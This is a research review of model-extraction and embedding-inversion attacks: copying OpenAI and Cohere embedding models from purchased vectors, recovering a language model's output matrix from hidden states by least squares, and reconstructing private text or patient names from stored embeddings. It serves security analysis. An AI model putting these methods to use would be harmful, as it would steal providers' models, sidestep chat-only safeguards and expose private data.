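Sha and colleagues also compared copying an image encoder from its vectors with copying a classifier built on that encoder from its predicted labels. When they used the target's own training images, the copy made from embeddings agreed with the original 78.5% of the time, and the copy made from labels 71.2%. With unrelated photographs of house numbers, the figures were 50.7% and 19.2%, so embeddings helped more when the copyist lacked the target's training images. This is direct evidence that embeddings can reveal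 more than category labels, but log-probabilities from a language model contain far more information than such labels.

Dziedzic, Boenisch and colleagues (2023) moved from images to text in *Sentence Embedding Encoders are Easy to Steal but Hard to Defend*, where they needed as few as one query for every 40 of the target's training examples. For image encoders, *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* (2022) cites an earlier attack that used less than a fifth as many queries as training had required. These ratios show that copying can cost much less than training, but they don't give the price of an attack, which could still take 25 million queries if the target had a billion training examples.

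The sentence-encoder experiment also gave the copyist advantages that an OpenAI customer would lack. According to Tamber and colleagues, the targets started from the public models TinyBERT, BERT base or RoBERTa large, and the copyist knew the architecture and drew texts from the same datasets the target had trained on. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) describes weaker assumptions. It says the copyist might learn the architecture family from the API but needs only a public model with vectors of the right length, and can use sentence pairs from any open source. In both accounts the targets were adapted public models, so the experiment did not show whether the method would work on a commercial one.

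### Copying OpenAI's and Cohere's models

Tamber and colleagues tried to copy OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0 from their vectors. They assumed the copyist knew only what the two companies had published. Their texts came from MS MARCO, a public Microsoft dataset built from real Bing searches, which has 8.8 million short web passages and 809,000 training queries. After removing duplicates and setting aside half a million texts to check progress, they had about 8.7 million text-vector pairs for each API.

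The vectors cost about $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere. The researchers trained two student models, BERT base (110 million parameters) and BERT large. Training BERT large took 268 hours on a single graphics processor, which would cost about $198 to rent. With BERT large, the total was about $286 for OpenAI's model and $266 for Cohere's, not counting the researchers' time. Training BERT base would cost $77.

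They tested the copies on search. Their main measure, nDCG@10, scores the first ten results by how many relevant documents they include and how high those documents rank, as a percentage of the best possible score. Two of the test sets use MS MARCO passages, the same kind of text the copies were trained on. The others come from BEIR, a benchmark that covers unfamiliar material such as COVID-19 research, financial questions and fact-checking. In the table below, the copy is BERT large and embeds both the queries and the passages.

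| Copied model | Test | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere embed-english-v3.0 | MS MARCO passages | 71.1 | 71.8 |
| Cohere embed-english-v3.0 | BEIR average | 52.8 | 47.1 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | MS MARCO passages | 71.7 | 68.8 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | BEIR average | 52.5 | 46.7 |

On familiar text, the copy of Cohere's model did as well as the original, and the copy of OpenAI's model came within three points. On unfamiliar subjects, both copies lost almost six points. They had been trained only on short web passages from MS MARCO. Tamber and colleagues expect that more varied training texts would narrow the gap, which is plausible because the researchers could have afforded vectors for other texts too.

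The copies also needed less data than the headline figure suggests. This table gives BERT base's average score on the MS MARCO tests after training on samples of different sizes.

| Copied model | 100,000 pairs | 400,000 pairs | 8.7 million pairs | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere embed-english-v3.0 | 67.5 | 69.8 | 71.4 | 71.1 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 59.4 | 64.9 | 68.6 | 71.7 |

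At Cohere's price, 100,000 vectors cost about 75 cents, and training on them took six hours, or roughly $4 of computing. The resulting copy scored less than four points below the original on familiar text. Many ordinary customers embed more than 100,000 passages when they index their documents.

The contrastive loss that had worked so well on images did worse here than cosine distance. With 100,000 Cohere pairs, cosine distance gave an average score of 52.1 over six test sets. The contrastive loss gave 47.1 or 21.2, depending on its temperature, which controls how sharply the loss separates similar texts. Tamber and colleagues suggest that pushing vectors apart may do harm when many texts are similar. They tried only two temperatures, so a better-tuned contrastive loss might match cosine distance, but cosine distance was good enough.

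A copyist can also learn from several providers at once. The researchers joined each OpenAI vector to the Cohere vector for the same text and trained BERT large on the combined vectors. This student averaged 57.7 on the six test sets, compared with 56.7 for the student trained on Cohere vectors alone and 55.0 for the one trained on OpenAI vectors alone.

All of these tests measure search, but customers also use embeddings for clustering and classification. Cohere's API embeds a text differently for each use, and the students learned only the versions for search queries and documents. The training passages were mostly a few lines long, so the students may do worse on long documents. OpenAI's model accepts texts of up to 8,192 tokens.

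### Searching vectors that someone has already bought

The stricter test of fidelity is to let the copy embed only the queries and search passages that the original has embedded.

An earlier draft by Tamber and colleagues gives BEIR averages for this arrangement, using a student the size of BERT base:

| Who embeds what | Cohere | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The API embeds queries and passages | 52.8 | 52.5 |
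| The copy embeds queries, the API embeds passages | 51.6 | 45.3 |
| The copy embeds queries and passages | 45.3 | 43.3 |

The copy of Cohere's model could replace the API for embedding queries with a loss of only 1.2 points. Queries are short, and Cohere's model had already embedded the documents, which is the harder task. The published version added BERT large, and this larger copy found slightly more of the relevant documents in the first 100 results than Cohere's model did.

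The copy of OpenAI's model was much less faithful. On the COVID-19 test, OpenAI's model scored 76.9, and the copy scored 61.1 when it embedded both the queries and the passages. When the copy embedded only the queries and searched OpenAI's passage vectors, the score fell to 49.6. The copy was usable as a search model on its own, but on this subject its vectors were too far from OpenAI's for the two models to be used together.

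### Why Cohere's model was easier to copy

Tamber and colleagues suspect that the two models' origins explain the difference. Cohere's public tokeniser suggests that the company built its model from a version of BERT, in which case the BERT students already had much in common with their teacher when training began. OpenAI's model probably has a different origin.

In the image experiments, a student did not need to share its target's architecture to copy it well. In *StolenEncoder*, Liu and colleagues used one student architecture to copy targets with seven different architectures, and each copy came close to its target's accuracy or exceeded it. Sha and colleagues also found that the choice of architecture made little difference. But the students in *StolenEncoder* started from random weights, so they could share only an architecture with the target. A BERT student may also share some starting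 weights with Cohere's model, which could help much more.

Other differences between the two targets could have the same effect. Cohere's vectors have 1,024 numbers, the same as the width of BERT large, so the BERT large student needed no extra matrix. OpenAI's have 3,072, and a student with a width of 768 or 1,024 can't produce vectors that vary independently in 3,072 directions. OpenAI's model may also be larger and therefore harder to imitate, but neither company has published its model's size. With only two targets, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

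The researchers tried only BERT models as students. They think a more recent language model might copy these APIs better, especially if the provider also started from a language model, so their results could understate how closely an embedding model can be copied in 2026.

Cohere had also published vectors for the MS MARCO passages and the BEIR datasets for researchers to use. Someone copying the model could train on many of the same text-vector pairs without paying Cohere or opening an account, even if Cohere closed the endpoint.

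### Did the API's vectors make the difference?

A student model can learn to search from other sources, so a good score doesn't show how much of its ability came from the API. One way to measure this would be to train the same BERT model on the same texts without the API's vectors, for instance by using MS MARCO's record of which passages answer which queries. Tamber and colleagues did not run this comparison.

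Liu and colleagues did run a no-query baseline for images. They trained an encoder on the copyist's own images and compared it with copies made from the same number of images. The scores below are for recognising traffic signs, where the target model scored 80.7%.

| Training method | 1,500 images | 2,500 images |
|---|---|---|
| No queries | 66.4% | 71.4% |
| Target's vectors, original images only | 44.5% | 51.5% |
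| Target's vectors, with altered images | 77.7% | 79.2% |

The full method closed about four-fifths of the gap between the home-made encoder and the target, so the vectors helped. But a copyist who used the same vectors without the altered images did worse than one who made no queries. The full method's advantage shrank from 11 points to 8 as the copyist's own collection grew. A copyist with plenty of data might therefore gain less from the target, though two collection sizes are too few to establish a trend.

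Another of their results shows why accuracy alone can mislead. On photographs of house numbers, a copy scored 77% while its target scored 60%, so some of the copy's skill did not come from the target. Liu and colleagues suspect that the copyist's training images were more like house numbers than the target's were.

For text, the evidence is indirect. Tamber and colleagues point out that search models trained on MS MARCO in the usual way tend to do well on its passages but worse than keyword search on BEIR. Their copies were trained only on MS MARCO texts and still came within six points of the APIs on BEIR. This suggests that the copies learned something from the vectors about unfamiliar subjects that they would not have learned from the texts alone. The size of that benefit is unclear because the usual training differs from theirs in other ways too.

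### What a copy is worth

Even if the students learned a great deal from the vectors, a copyist gains little by making a model that is no better than a free one. Tamber and colleagues mention such a free model, a BERT-base model from the openly released Arctic-Embed family. Merrick and colleagues trained it conventionally, without imitating OpenAI's or Cohere's API. It scored 55.1 on the retrieval part of the MTEB benchmark, compared with 55.4 for OpenAI's model and 55.0 for Cohere's.

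The copies' scores of 47.1 and 46.7 can't be compared directly with 55.1, because they are averages over a different set of tests. The gaps are still informative, since the free model scored 0.3 points below OpenAI's on one set, while the copy scored 5.8 points below on the other. Anyone who only wanted a good search model of that size would have done better to download one.

This comparison is still relevant to text-embedding-3-large, which OpenAI has not replaced. It is less relevant to newer products such as Google's gemini-embedding-2, because customers who embed images, audio or video can't switch to a free text-only model. The wider the gap between a paid model and the best free one on a particular task, the more a copy of the paid model could be worth.

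Two embedding models place the same text in unrelated positions, so a free model like Arctic-Embed, however good, can't be used to search documents embedded by OpenAI. A faithful copy of OpenAI's model can, and it also lets a company keep its queries private and answer them without waiting for a remote server.

The value of that compatibility depends on the size of the archive and on who holds the texts. A company with ten million passages of 200 tokens each could embed them all again with OpenAI's large model for $260, which is about what a copy costs. Switching to a free model would cost only the computing. With a billion passages, using OpenAI's model again would cost $26,000, which makes a copy more attractive. Compatibility matters most to someone who has the vectors but not the texts and so can't embed the documents again.

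Low prices also weaken the motive to copy a model to save money. Copying OpenAI's model costs $286, which would buy embeddings for about 11 million passages of 200 tokens. A customer with fewer passages would spend more on copying than on the API and get a worse model. Copying made more financial sense for Clarifai's encoder, which cost $3.20 per 1,000 images, compared with less than three cents per 1,000 passages for OpenAI's model. Liu and colleagues paid $932 to train and test their classifiers through Clarifai's API, but the queries that let them copy the encoder cost $16.

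A competitor might still want to sell a copy, and Tamber and colleagues warn that attackers could use one to design inputs that also fool the original.

Nobody appears to have repeated their experiment on the endpoints that providers introduced in 2025 and 2026. Recent research on embedding models has mostly addressed other questions. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) studies commercial APIs, but measures how much of a text an attacker can recover from its vector. Raelijohn and colleagues show that an outsider who sees only which documents a search system returns can work out which of several known embedding models the system uses, but they did not try to copy the model from those results. It is therefore still unclear how much selling search results instead of vectors would protect a provider's embedding model.

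None of these experiments copied a text-generating model. Every model Liu and colleagues copied was an image encoder, although they describe GPT-3 as an encoder that OpenAI sells as a service. None of the experiments recovered the target's parameters either. In the attack on OpenAI and Cohere, the researchers chose to use BERT's architecture and width, and training did not reveal the target's architecture or width. Even a perfect copy of text-embedding-3-large, whatever OpenAI built it from, would only return a vector for each text and could not generate text.

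## What would change if the vectors came from the text-generating model itself?

An endpoint that returned a chatbot's own final hidden states would expose far more than one like Google's, which serves a retrained model. The length of a single vector would reveal the chatbot's width. If the attacker could also get log-probabilities, they could calculate the output projection matrix exactly and use it to convert every later vector into a full set of next-token probabilities. The earlier layers would stay hidden. OpenAI sold similar vectors in 2022, but it retrained the models first.

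### Solving for the last matrix

The 2024 attack recovered W only up to an unknown matrix G. Access to the hidden states would remove that ambiguity. The example below illustrates this with ordinary linear algebra and is not a published attack.

Take a model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens, and send it two prompts. Each inner bracket is a row:

W = [[1, 0], [0, 1], [1, 1]]

H = [[2, 1], [1, 3]]

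Q = W · H = [[2, 1], [1, 3], [3, 4]]

The columns of H are the hidden states for the two prompts, (2, 1) and (1, 3), and the columns of Q are the logits. An attacker who sees only Q can't tell this model from another one:

W′ = [[1, 1], [0, 1], [1, 2]]

H′ = [[1, −2], [1, 3]]

The product W′ · H′ is also Q. But if the API returns H, the attacker can multiply Q by its inverse:

W = Q · H⁻¹, where H⁻¹ = [[0.6, −0.2], [−0.2, 0.4]]

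The first row of the result is (1, 0), because 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.2 = 1 and −2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.4 = 0. This matches the first row of W. The other rows are (0, 1) and (1, 1).

APIs round their numbers, so against a real model the attacker would send more prompts than the width and look for the matrix with the smallest total squared error. This method is called least squares, and it has a standard formula:

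W = Q · Hᵀ · (H · Hᵀ)⁻¹

Log-probabilities work almost as well as logits. They differ from the logits by one unknown constant per prompt, which cancels when the attacker subtracts one token's value from another's. The attacker still can't determine a single row of numbers that the provider could add to every row of W without changing any probability. For the smallest LLaMA model, that row contains 4,096 unknowns, compared with about 17 million in G.

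This is consistent with the proof by Carlini and colleagues that logits alone can't determine W. They construct a second model by rotating the output of every layer and undoing the rotation wherever a later layer, or W, uses it. The two models have different matrices but give identical logits. Their hidden states differ, so an attacker who could see those states would know which of the two the provider runs.

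Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021) did the same kind of calculation on real networks in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*. Their targets were text classifiers made by adding one private layer to the public model BERT. The attacker sent each text to the target to get log-probabilities for the possible labels, and ran the same text through their own copy of BERT to get the hidden state. The attacker then used least squares to calculate the private layer.

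When the target used BERT unchanged, the method produced a copy that gave the same label as the target on every test input. Copying a classifier that judged whether film reviews were positive took 769 queries, one more than BERT base's width. A task with three labels took about twice as many queries as the width.

The attacker in that experiment could compute the hidden states because the encoder was public. For a private model, an endpoint that returned the hidden states would give the attacker the same information. A larger vocabulary wouldn't require more prompts, because the attacker solves for each token's row of W separately and every row has the same number of unknowns. But the attacker would need log-probabilities for many more tokens.

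### What the attacker would gain

An attacker could find the model's width by counting the numbers in one vector. The 2024 attack needed up to 40 million queries to find the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106.

The attacker could also do without logit bias, the option that providers restricted after the 2024 attack. If the API returns log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, each position in a text gives four equations of this form:

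log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · g(p)

where wᵢ and wⱼ are the rows of W for two of the tokens. With g(p) known, these equations are linear in the unknown rows. The smallest LLaMA model has 131 million such unknowns, so the attacker would need at least 33 million positions. Rare tokens seldom reach the top five, and their rows might stay unknown. The common tokens, which make up most text, would be easier.

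Even from ordinary text, an attacker who knows the hidden state before each token the model chose can fit W by softmax regression, a standard statistical method for predicting a category from a list of numbers. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues note that their attack is closely related to softmax regression. Fitting W from text would take many more samples than fitting it from log-probabilities, because one chosen token reveals much less than a log-probability. If the model always picks the likeliest token, the text reveals only which token ranked first at each step. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) points out that multiplying all of a classifier's logits by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged. Multiplying the language model's logits this way would likewise leave its text unchanged.

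Once the attacker has W, they can multiply it by the endpoint's vector for any text to get the logits for every possible next token. A provider that had withdrawn log-probabilities to protect its model would in effect be selling complete sets of them again.

The attacker could even use the model to generate text. They would send a prompt, calculate the most likely next token, add it to the text and send the longer text back. Generating a 500-token answer to a short prompt would mean sending about 125,000 tokens in total, which would cost less than two cents at the $0.13 per million that OpenAI charges for its large embedding model. Safeguards that the provider applied only to its chat service would not cover this route.

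These gains depend heavily on what the attacker could already get. Someone with complete logits gains little, because the calculation in the 2024 attack also yields the hidden states in scrambled coordinates:

Vᵀ = G⁻¹ · H

For that attacker, the endpoint adds only the true coordinates, which some uses of a stolen last layer don't need. For example, *Pandora's White-Box* (2024) describes an attack that detects whether a text was in a language model's training data. The attack calculates how the model's error on the text would change with small changes to W, and it needs W only up to the usual symmetries. It did better than other attacks that work without full access to a pretrained model, but worse than attacks with full access.

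True coordinates would matter more for models such as GPT-2 that use one matrix as both the input embedding table and the output projection. The attacker would know the exact vectors that enter the first layer and leave the last one.

Attackers would still not know the layers in between. Even with hidden states from the end of the model, obstacles such as attention and inputs made of whole tokens would make those layers hard to extract. Work on exact extraction still mostly concerns simpler networks. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, for example, targets a fully connected ReLU network, not a transformer.

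If an endpoint returned the states from every layer, an attacker would see each layer's input and output, and could in principle fit the layers one at a time instead of all at once. Least squares would not fit a layer in one step, because each layer is nonlinear.

### How much do the usual output steps protect?

Embedding endpoints usually process the hidden states before returning them, and some of these steps protect the model much better than others.

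Scaling each vector to length 1 protects very little. If the model's width is d, each prompt adds d independent equations but only one unknown, the original length of its vector, so d + 1 prompts are generally enough to recover W up to a single overall factor. The attacker can then rank the possible next tokens for a new text but can't tell how confident the model is, because the missing length acts like an unknown temperature.

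If the endpoint averages the tokens' hidden states, an attacker can sometimes still recover the individual states. In a model that reads only from left to right, adding a token doesn't change the hidden states of the tokens before it. Suppose the first token's state is (2, 1) and the second's is (1, 3). The endpoint returns (2, 1) for the first token alone and the average, (1.5, 2), for both. The attacker doubles the average to get (3, 4), then subtracts (2, 1) to get the second state, (1, 3).

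This trick requires the averaged vectors at their original lengths, so rescaling them makes it harder. It fails if the model uses bidirectional attention, as Gemini Embedding 2 does, because each new token then changes the states of all earlier tokens.

A learned projection takes away the true coordinates. If the provider multiplies every hidden state by a secret square matrix A that has an inverse, the logits still fit the returned vectors:

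Q = (W · A⁻¹) · (A · H)

With the projection, least squares gives W · A⁻¹, so the attacker again knows W only up to an unknown matrix. But W · A⁻¹ still converts the returned vectors into logits, so the attacker can still calculate probabilities and generate text, which is more useful than knowing W exactly.

If the projection makes the vectors longer, they have more dimensions than the model's width. An attacker can still find the width by collecting many vectors and looking for the sudden drop in their singular values, as in the attack on logits. A projection that makes the vectors shorter protects the model more because it discards information.

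Cutting off the end of each vector also discards information. In the example, an endpoint that returned only the first number of each hidden state would return 2 and 1. The attacker could explain the same logits with a different matrix:

W″ = [[1, 0], [−1, 1], [0, 1]]

This matrix fits if the missing numbers are 3 and 4 instead of 1 and 3. Even the first column of W″ is wrong, although the attacker knows the numbers it multiplies. OpenAI lets customers choose shorter vectors, but that gives no protection as long as they can also request the full length, so the provider would have to enforce the shorter length.

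The calculation also breaks if the vector comes from an earlier layer. The remaining layers transform the state nonlinearly before it reaches W, so no matrix converts the returned vector into the logits exactly. Least squares would give an approximation, which would probably be worse with more layers in between.

Retraining has a similar effect, which Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues measured. They fine-tuned the target's BERT along with its private layer, while the attacker still used the public version. The agreement figures below are for BERT base.

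| Task | BERT unchanged | BERT fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two labels | 100% | 83% |
| Relation between two sentences, three labels | 100% | 44% |

Random guessing would get about 33% on a balanced task with three labels, so a copy with 44% agreement is poor. The attacker also used more queries against the fine-tuned targets than against the unchanged ones. Agreement fell steadily as the owner raised the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights.

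Fine-tuning raised the target's own accuracy from 75% to 91% on film reviews and from 43% to 83% on the three-label task, so the owner would want to do it anyway. A provider that retrains a generating model to produce better embeddings also gets some protection.

The percentages don't carry over directly to commercial embedding models. The owner in this experiment trained for three passes through one task's data, whereas Google retrains Gemini on a very large collection of text pairs and changes how information flows between tokens. Those changes probably move the hidden states further from the original model's, but outsiders can't measure how far without the original weights.

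### OpenAI's GPT-3 embeddings of 2022

OpenAI's first embedding endpoint was much closer to the text-generating model than Google's is now. *Introducing text and code embeddings* (2022) described the endpoint's models as "descendants of GPT‑3". They shared their names (ada, babbage, curie and davinci) with the company's text-generating models.

*Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made embeddings for text and code. The researchers started from the weights of GPT models and added a marker to the beginning and end of each text. They used the last layer's hidden state for the end marker as the embedding, without averaging the states or adding a projection, so the vector's length was the width of the embedding model.

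Training changes the numbers in a model's matrices but not usually their shapes, so an embedding model that starts from a GPT model keeps the GPT model's width unless someone redesigns it. Neelakantan and colleagues listed four sizes, S, M, L and XL, with vectors of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 12,288 numbers. They did not say which product each size corresponded to, but a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *What version of GPT is `text-embedding-ada-002` based on?*, matches the same four lengths to the product names.

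| Name | Vector length in 2022 | Width of the text-generating model found in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| babbage | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| curie | 4,096 | not tested |
| davinci | 12,288 | not tested |

Developers could thus have inferred the correct widths of ada and babbage from the vector lengths about two years before Carlini and colleagues found them from log-probabilities. OpenAI also told developers in its documentation that embedding size varied "with the complexity of the underlying model".

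A reader still had to assume that the ada embedding model came from the ada that wrote text, so the embeddings were a good clue to the text model's width but did not confirm it. This is consistent with Carlini and colleagues' statement that nobody had confirmed the widths before them. Outsiders also had clues from benchmarks. In 2021, Gao tried to work out the sizes of OpenAI's models by comparing their scores with those of models whose sizes researchers had published.

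In the next generation, anyone who relied on the name would have got the width wrong. The vectors from text-embedding-ada-002 have 1,536 numbers, while the text-generating ada has a width of 1,024. The text-generating babbage-002 also has a width of 1,536, but a matching number doesn't show that two models are related. Shorter vectors also turned out to be good enough for customers. In OpenAI's *New and improved embedding model*, text-embedding-ada-002 scored 53.3 on a set of search tests, compared with 52.8 for the davinci model, whose vectors were eight times as long.

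The 2022 vectors would have been much less likely to reveal the output projection matrices, because Neelakantan and colleagues retrained the models with a contrastive objective, which moved the hidden states away from those of the text-generating versions. OpenAI also scaled the vectors to length 1, though that alone would not have stopped an attacker. The results with fine-tuned BERT suggest that least squares would have given a rough approximation at best. Neither Neelakantan and colleagues nor Carlini and colleagues tried this method.

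Shevlane counted these embeddings as deeper access to GPT-3, and he was right about the width, at least for the two models researchers later checked.

OpenAI had a practical reason to retrain, because search needs one good vector per text. Neelakantan and colleagues explain that a text-generating model usually spreads information about its input over many hidden states, and most such models never learn to put it all into one vector. A provider that wants to sell useful embeddings therefore has a commercial reason not to sell the chatbot's raw hidden states.

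### Would hidden states make a better copy than text?

A competitor who wants a working chatbot needs a student model that writes as well as the teacher, not a copy of the teacher's exact matrices. The question is whether hidden states would train the student better than text or log-probabilities bought with the same money.

One reason hidden states might add theft risk is that each answer would contain much more data. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits of information. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits, over 4,000 times as many.

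But that comparison exaggerates the advantage of seeing the final hidden state. The logits are the model's output matrix, W, multiplied by that state. If W's columns are independent, anyone who knows W can calculate the state from the logits. The state therefore contains no more information about the next token than the complete logits do, though it contains much more than five log-probabilities, and more still than one chosen token. So the advantage depends on which of these outputs the provider already sells.

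Training a student model to match the vectors may also work less well than training it to match the probabilities. Some changes to a hidden state strongly affect which token comes next, while others hardly affect it. A loss that compares hidden states number by number treats both kinds of error alike, so some of the training may go toward correcting differences that never show up in the text. A loss based on probabilities penalises only errors that affect the student's predictions.

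The number of vectors matters as much as their content. In the discussion under OpenAI's *Introducing Embeddings*, which announced the first endpoint's public beta, a customer asked whether the entries in the response stood for separate tokens. OpenAI replied that it returned one embedding for the whole input. For a 500-token text and a model with a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, the difference is large:

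| What the API returns | Numbers per text |
|---|---|
| One vector for the whole text | 4,096 |
| The final hidden state of every token | about 2 million |
| The hidden state of every token at every layer | about 66 million |

A final state for every token gives the student a target at each of the 500 positions, as training on text does. States from every layer would also expose intermediate steps of the teacher's computation. A single pooled vector provides only one target for the whole text, and it doesn't specify which word should follow which.

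Pang and colleagues argue that text has the advantage of teaching the task directly. That seems right for ordinary embedding endpoints, because an embedding describes a text that the person copying the model already has. It doesn't contain the answer the chatbot would have written, so anyone who wants worked solutions or examples of tool use has to buy those as text first.

An attacker can also use text to train any student model, by tokenising the teacher's answers with the student's own tokeniser. The teacher's hidden states for each token, however, line up with the student's only if both models split the text the same way or the attacker finds a way to match them.

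These arguments favour text over the pooled vectors of a retrained embedding model. The case for text over raw final states is weaker, because an attacker who had recovered W could use those states to generate text and calculate complete probabilities, and so would have all three kinds of training data.

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues provide some evidence on combining learning with calculation, although they tested classifiers. Their attacker first fine-tuned a copy on the target's label probabilities, then used the copy's own hidden states to recalculate its last layer by least squares. When the attacker made a tenth as many queries as the target had training examples, this second step matched or improved the copy's accuracy in 17 of 18 combinations of model and task. The gains were at most about three percentage points. With far fewer queries, the second step usually made the copy worse,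 probably because the copy's hidden states were still too unlike the target's. An endpoint that returned the target's true states would remove that problem, but the experiment doesn't show how much this would help an attacker copy a text-generating model.

To measure how much more a student model learns from hidden states, researchers would have to train three identical students, one on a language model's text, one on its log-probabilities and one on its hidden states, with the same prompts and budget. None of the experiments discussed so far made this comparison, so the case for a large advantage from hidden states rests on the mathematics of the last layer and on arguments about how much information each output carries.

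## What else do embeddings give away, and does it help someone copy the model?

An embedding can reveal much of the text it was made from. In the best-known experiment, researchers recovered 92% of short passages word for word from their embeddings. This is a risk to whoever owns the text, but it rarely helps anyone copy the model, because someone copying a model sends their own texts to the endpoint and so already has them.

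Researchers use the term "inversion" for reconstructing a text from its vector embedding. It matters because many companies keep vectors of private documents in databases, often run by another firm, and assume nobody can read the vectors.

### Guess, embed, compare, correct

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, treat inversion as a search for the text whose vector is closest to the stolen one:

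x̂ = argmax cos(φ(x), e)

Here e is the stolen vector, φ is the embedding model, x is any candidate text and x̂ is the best candidate. Nobody can try every possible text, so the Vec2Text method starts with a guess and improves it.

A first model, trained on millions of text-vector pairs, takes the stolen vector and generates a guess at the original text. The attacker sends this guess to the embedding model and compares its vector with the stolen one. A second model takes both vectors, the difference between them and the guess, and generates a corrected text. The attacker embeds the new text and repeats the cycle. If the two vectors match exactly, the attacker can be confident that the text is right, because different texts almost never share a vector.

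The strongest version keeps several candidate texts in each round instead of one, a technique called beam search. The table gives the share of texts that Vec2Text recovered exactly.

| Embedding model and text length | First guess only | 50 rounds | 50 rounds with beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, 32 tokens | 0% | 40.6% | 92.0% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002, about 32 tokens | 0% | 14.8% | 60.9% |
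| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002, about 81 tokens | 0.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% |

The 92% rate therefore applies to GTR-base, an open model, and to 32-token Wikipedia passages like those used to train the attack. With OpenAI's model and passages of about 81 tokens, the rate was 8%. But an attacker may not need every word. Vec2Text recovered only 26% of clinical notes exactly from their GTR-base vectors, but it recovered 89% of the patients' full names. These notes were also cut to 32 tokens.

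Newer commercial models are vulnerable too. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* applied Vec2Text to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. Ignoring capitalization, it recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions, 24.5% of general instructions and 9.8% of code snippets. The attack used at most five rounds and no beam search over whole texts, so a more persistent attacker might do better. But the experiment didn't test how much could be guessed without the vectors, and some of the health questions used stock phrases that may have made them easy to guess.

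All of these results concern privacy. Vec2Text learns from text-vector pairs, as a copy of an embedding model does, but it turns vectors into text, so it can't embed a new document or answer a search query.

### Inversion with less access

Vec2Text needs a large set of training pairs and repeated access to the embedding model, but later methods need less. According to Raelijohn and colleagues, ZSInvert skips the training. A general language model writes a rough candidate text, then repeatedly paraphrases and corrects it, guided by how close each version's vector is to the stolen one. The attacker still has to query the embedding model. ZSInvert recovers the key information in a text, though not necessarily its wording, so it too matters for privacy.

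Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, do most of the work on the attacker's own computer. They train a text generator to invert vectors from an open model, using 150,000 public texts. They then convert the stolen vectors into the open model's vector space with a single matrix, which they calculate from up to 1,000 leaked texts and their vectors:

M = (Vᵀ · V)⁻¹ · Vᵀ · A

The rows of V are the leaked vectors, and the rows of A are the open model's vectors for the same texts. The conversion is again fitted by least squares. The converted vectors from OpenAI's large model had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to the open model's.

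The attack in *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) needs no leaked pairs. A language model proposes the text one token at a time, and the attacker checks 150 candidates against the real embedding model in the first step, 40 in the second and fewer after that. The attacker also uses the returned vectors to update a matrix that estimates the vectors of the remaining candidates, which saves queries.

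*Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (Huang, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker can't query the embedding model but has 8,000 leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. The attacker first builds a rough copy of the model from a public encoder and one trained matrix, then uses the copy to produce more training data for a text generator. Finally, the attacker applies the generator to the stolen vectors.

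The scores below are ROUGE-L scores for OpenAI embedding models. ROUGE-L measures how much of the original wording a reconstruction contains in the right order, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | What the attacker needs besides the stolen vector | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| ALGEN | Up to 1,000 leaked pairs | about 41 |
| Zero2Text | Queries to the embedding model | about 26 |
| Transferable attack | 8,000 leaked pairs | 13 to 22 |

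These scores come from different texts, so they can't be used to rank the methods. ALGEN scored only 14 to 15 when Kim and colleagues tested it with leaked pairs from a different collection than the target texts. Vec2Text scored below 10 in the same comparison, but they had trained it on 1,000 pairs instead of millions. For scale, ALGEN scored about 7 when Chen and colleagues gave it random vectors.

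Even a poor reconstruction can do harm. Huang and colleagues report that their attack identified attributes such as age, sex and disease in clinical notes with 80% to 99% accuracy.

Zero2Text matters for privacy rather than theft, because the attacker gets only a text and a temporary matrix fitted to it. The other two methods also have some bearing on theft. Huang and colleagues make a rough functional copy of the target, but they use the copy to help recover text rather than using recovered text to make the copy. On question-and-answer passages, the copy raised the ROUGE-L score from 14 to 22.

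ALGEN suggests that an attacker could make a crude copy of OpenAI's model from the same 1,000 pairs by fitting a matrix in the opposite direction, from the open model's vectors to OpenAI's. ALGEN's scores measure how well the attacker recovers text, so they don't show how well such a copy would work for search.

### Translating vectors without any matching texts

Leaked pairs are hard to get if a thief has stolen only vectors. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has a large collection of vectors from an unknown model but has no matching texts and cannot query that model. The attacker can run some other embedding model, but knows only that the vectors represent text in, say, English.

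Their method, vec2vec, learns to translate between the two models' vector spaces. In the main experiment, it trained on a million vectors from each model, and the two sets came from different texts. One part translates vectors, and another is trained to distinguish the translations from genuine vectors, which makes the translator produce more realistic ones. Training also penalises the translator if translating a vector to the other space and back changes it, or if the vectors of two similar texts end up far apart.

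The researchers tested each translated vector by checking whether, of 8,192 candidates, the right text's vector was closest to it. For new texts from the collection used in training, this held 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the pair of models. Results varied much more on clinical notes, where translation from Granite to GTR succeeded 60% of the time and from GTR to E5 only 1%. All of these models were open.

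The average cosine similarity between translated and true vectors overstates the method's reliability. It was 0.87 for translations from Granite to GTE, but a simpler matching method scored 0.85 on the same test and almost never found the right text.

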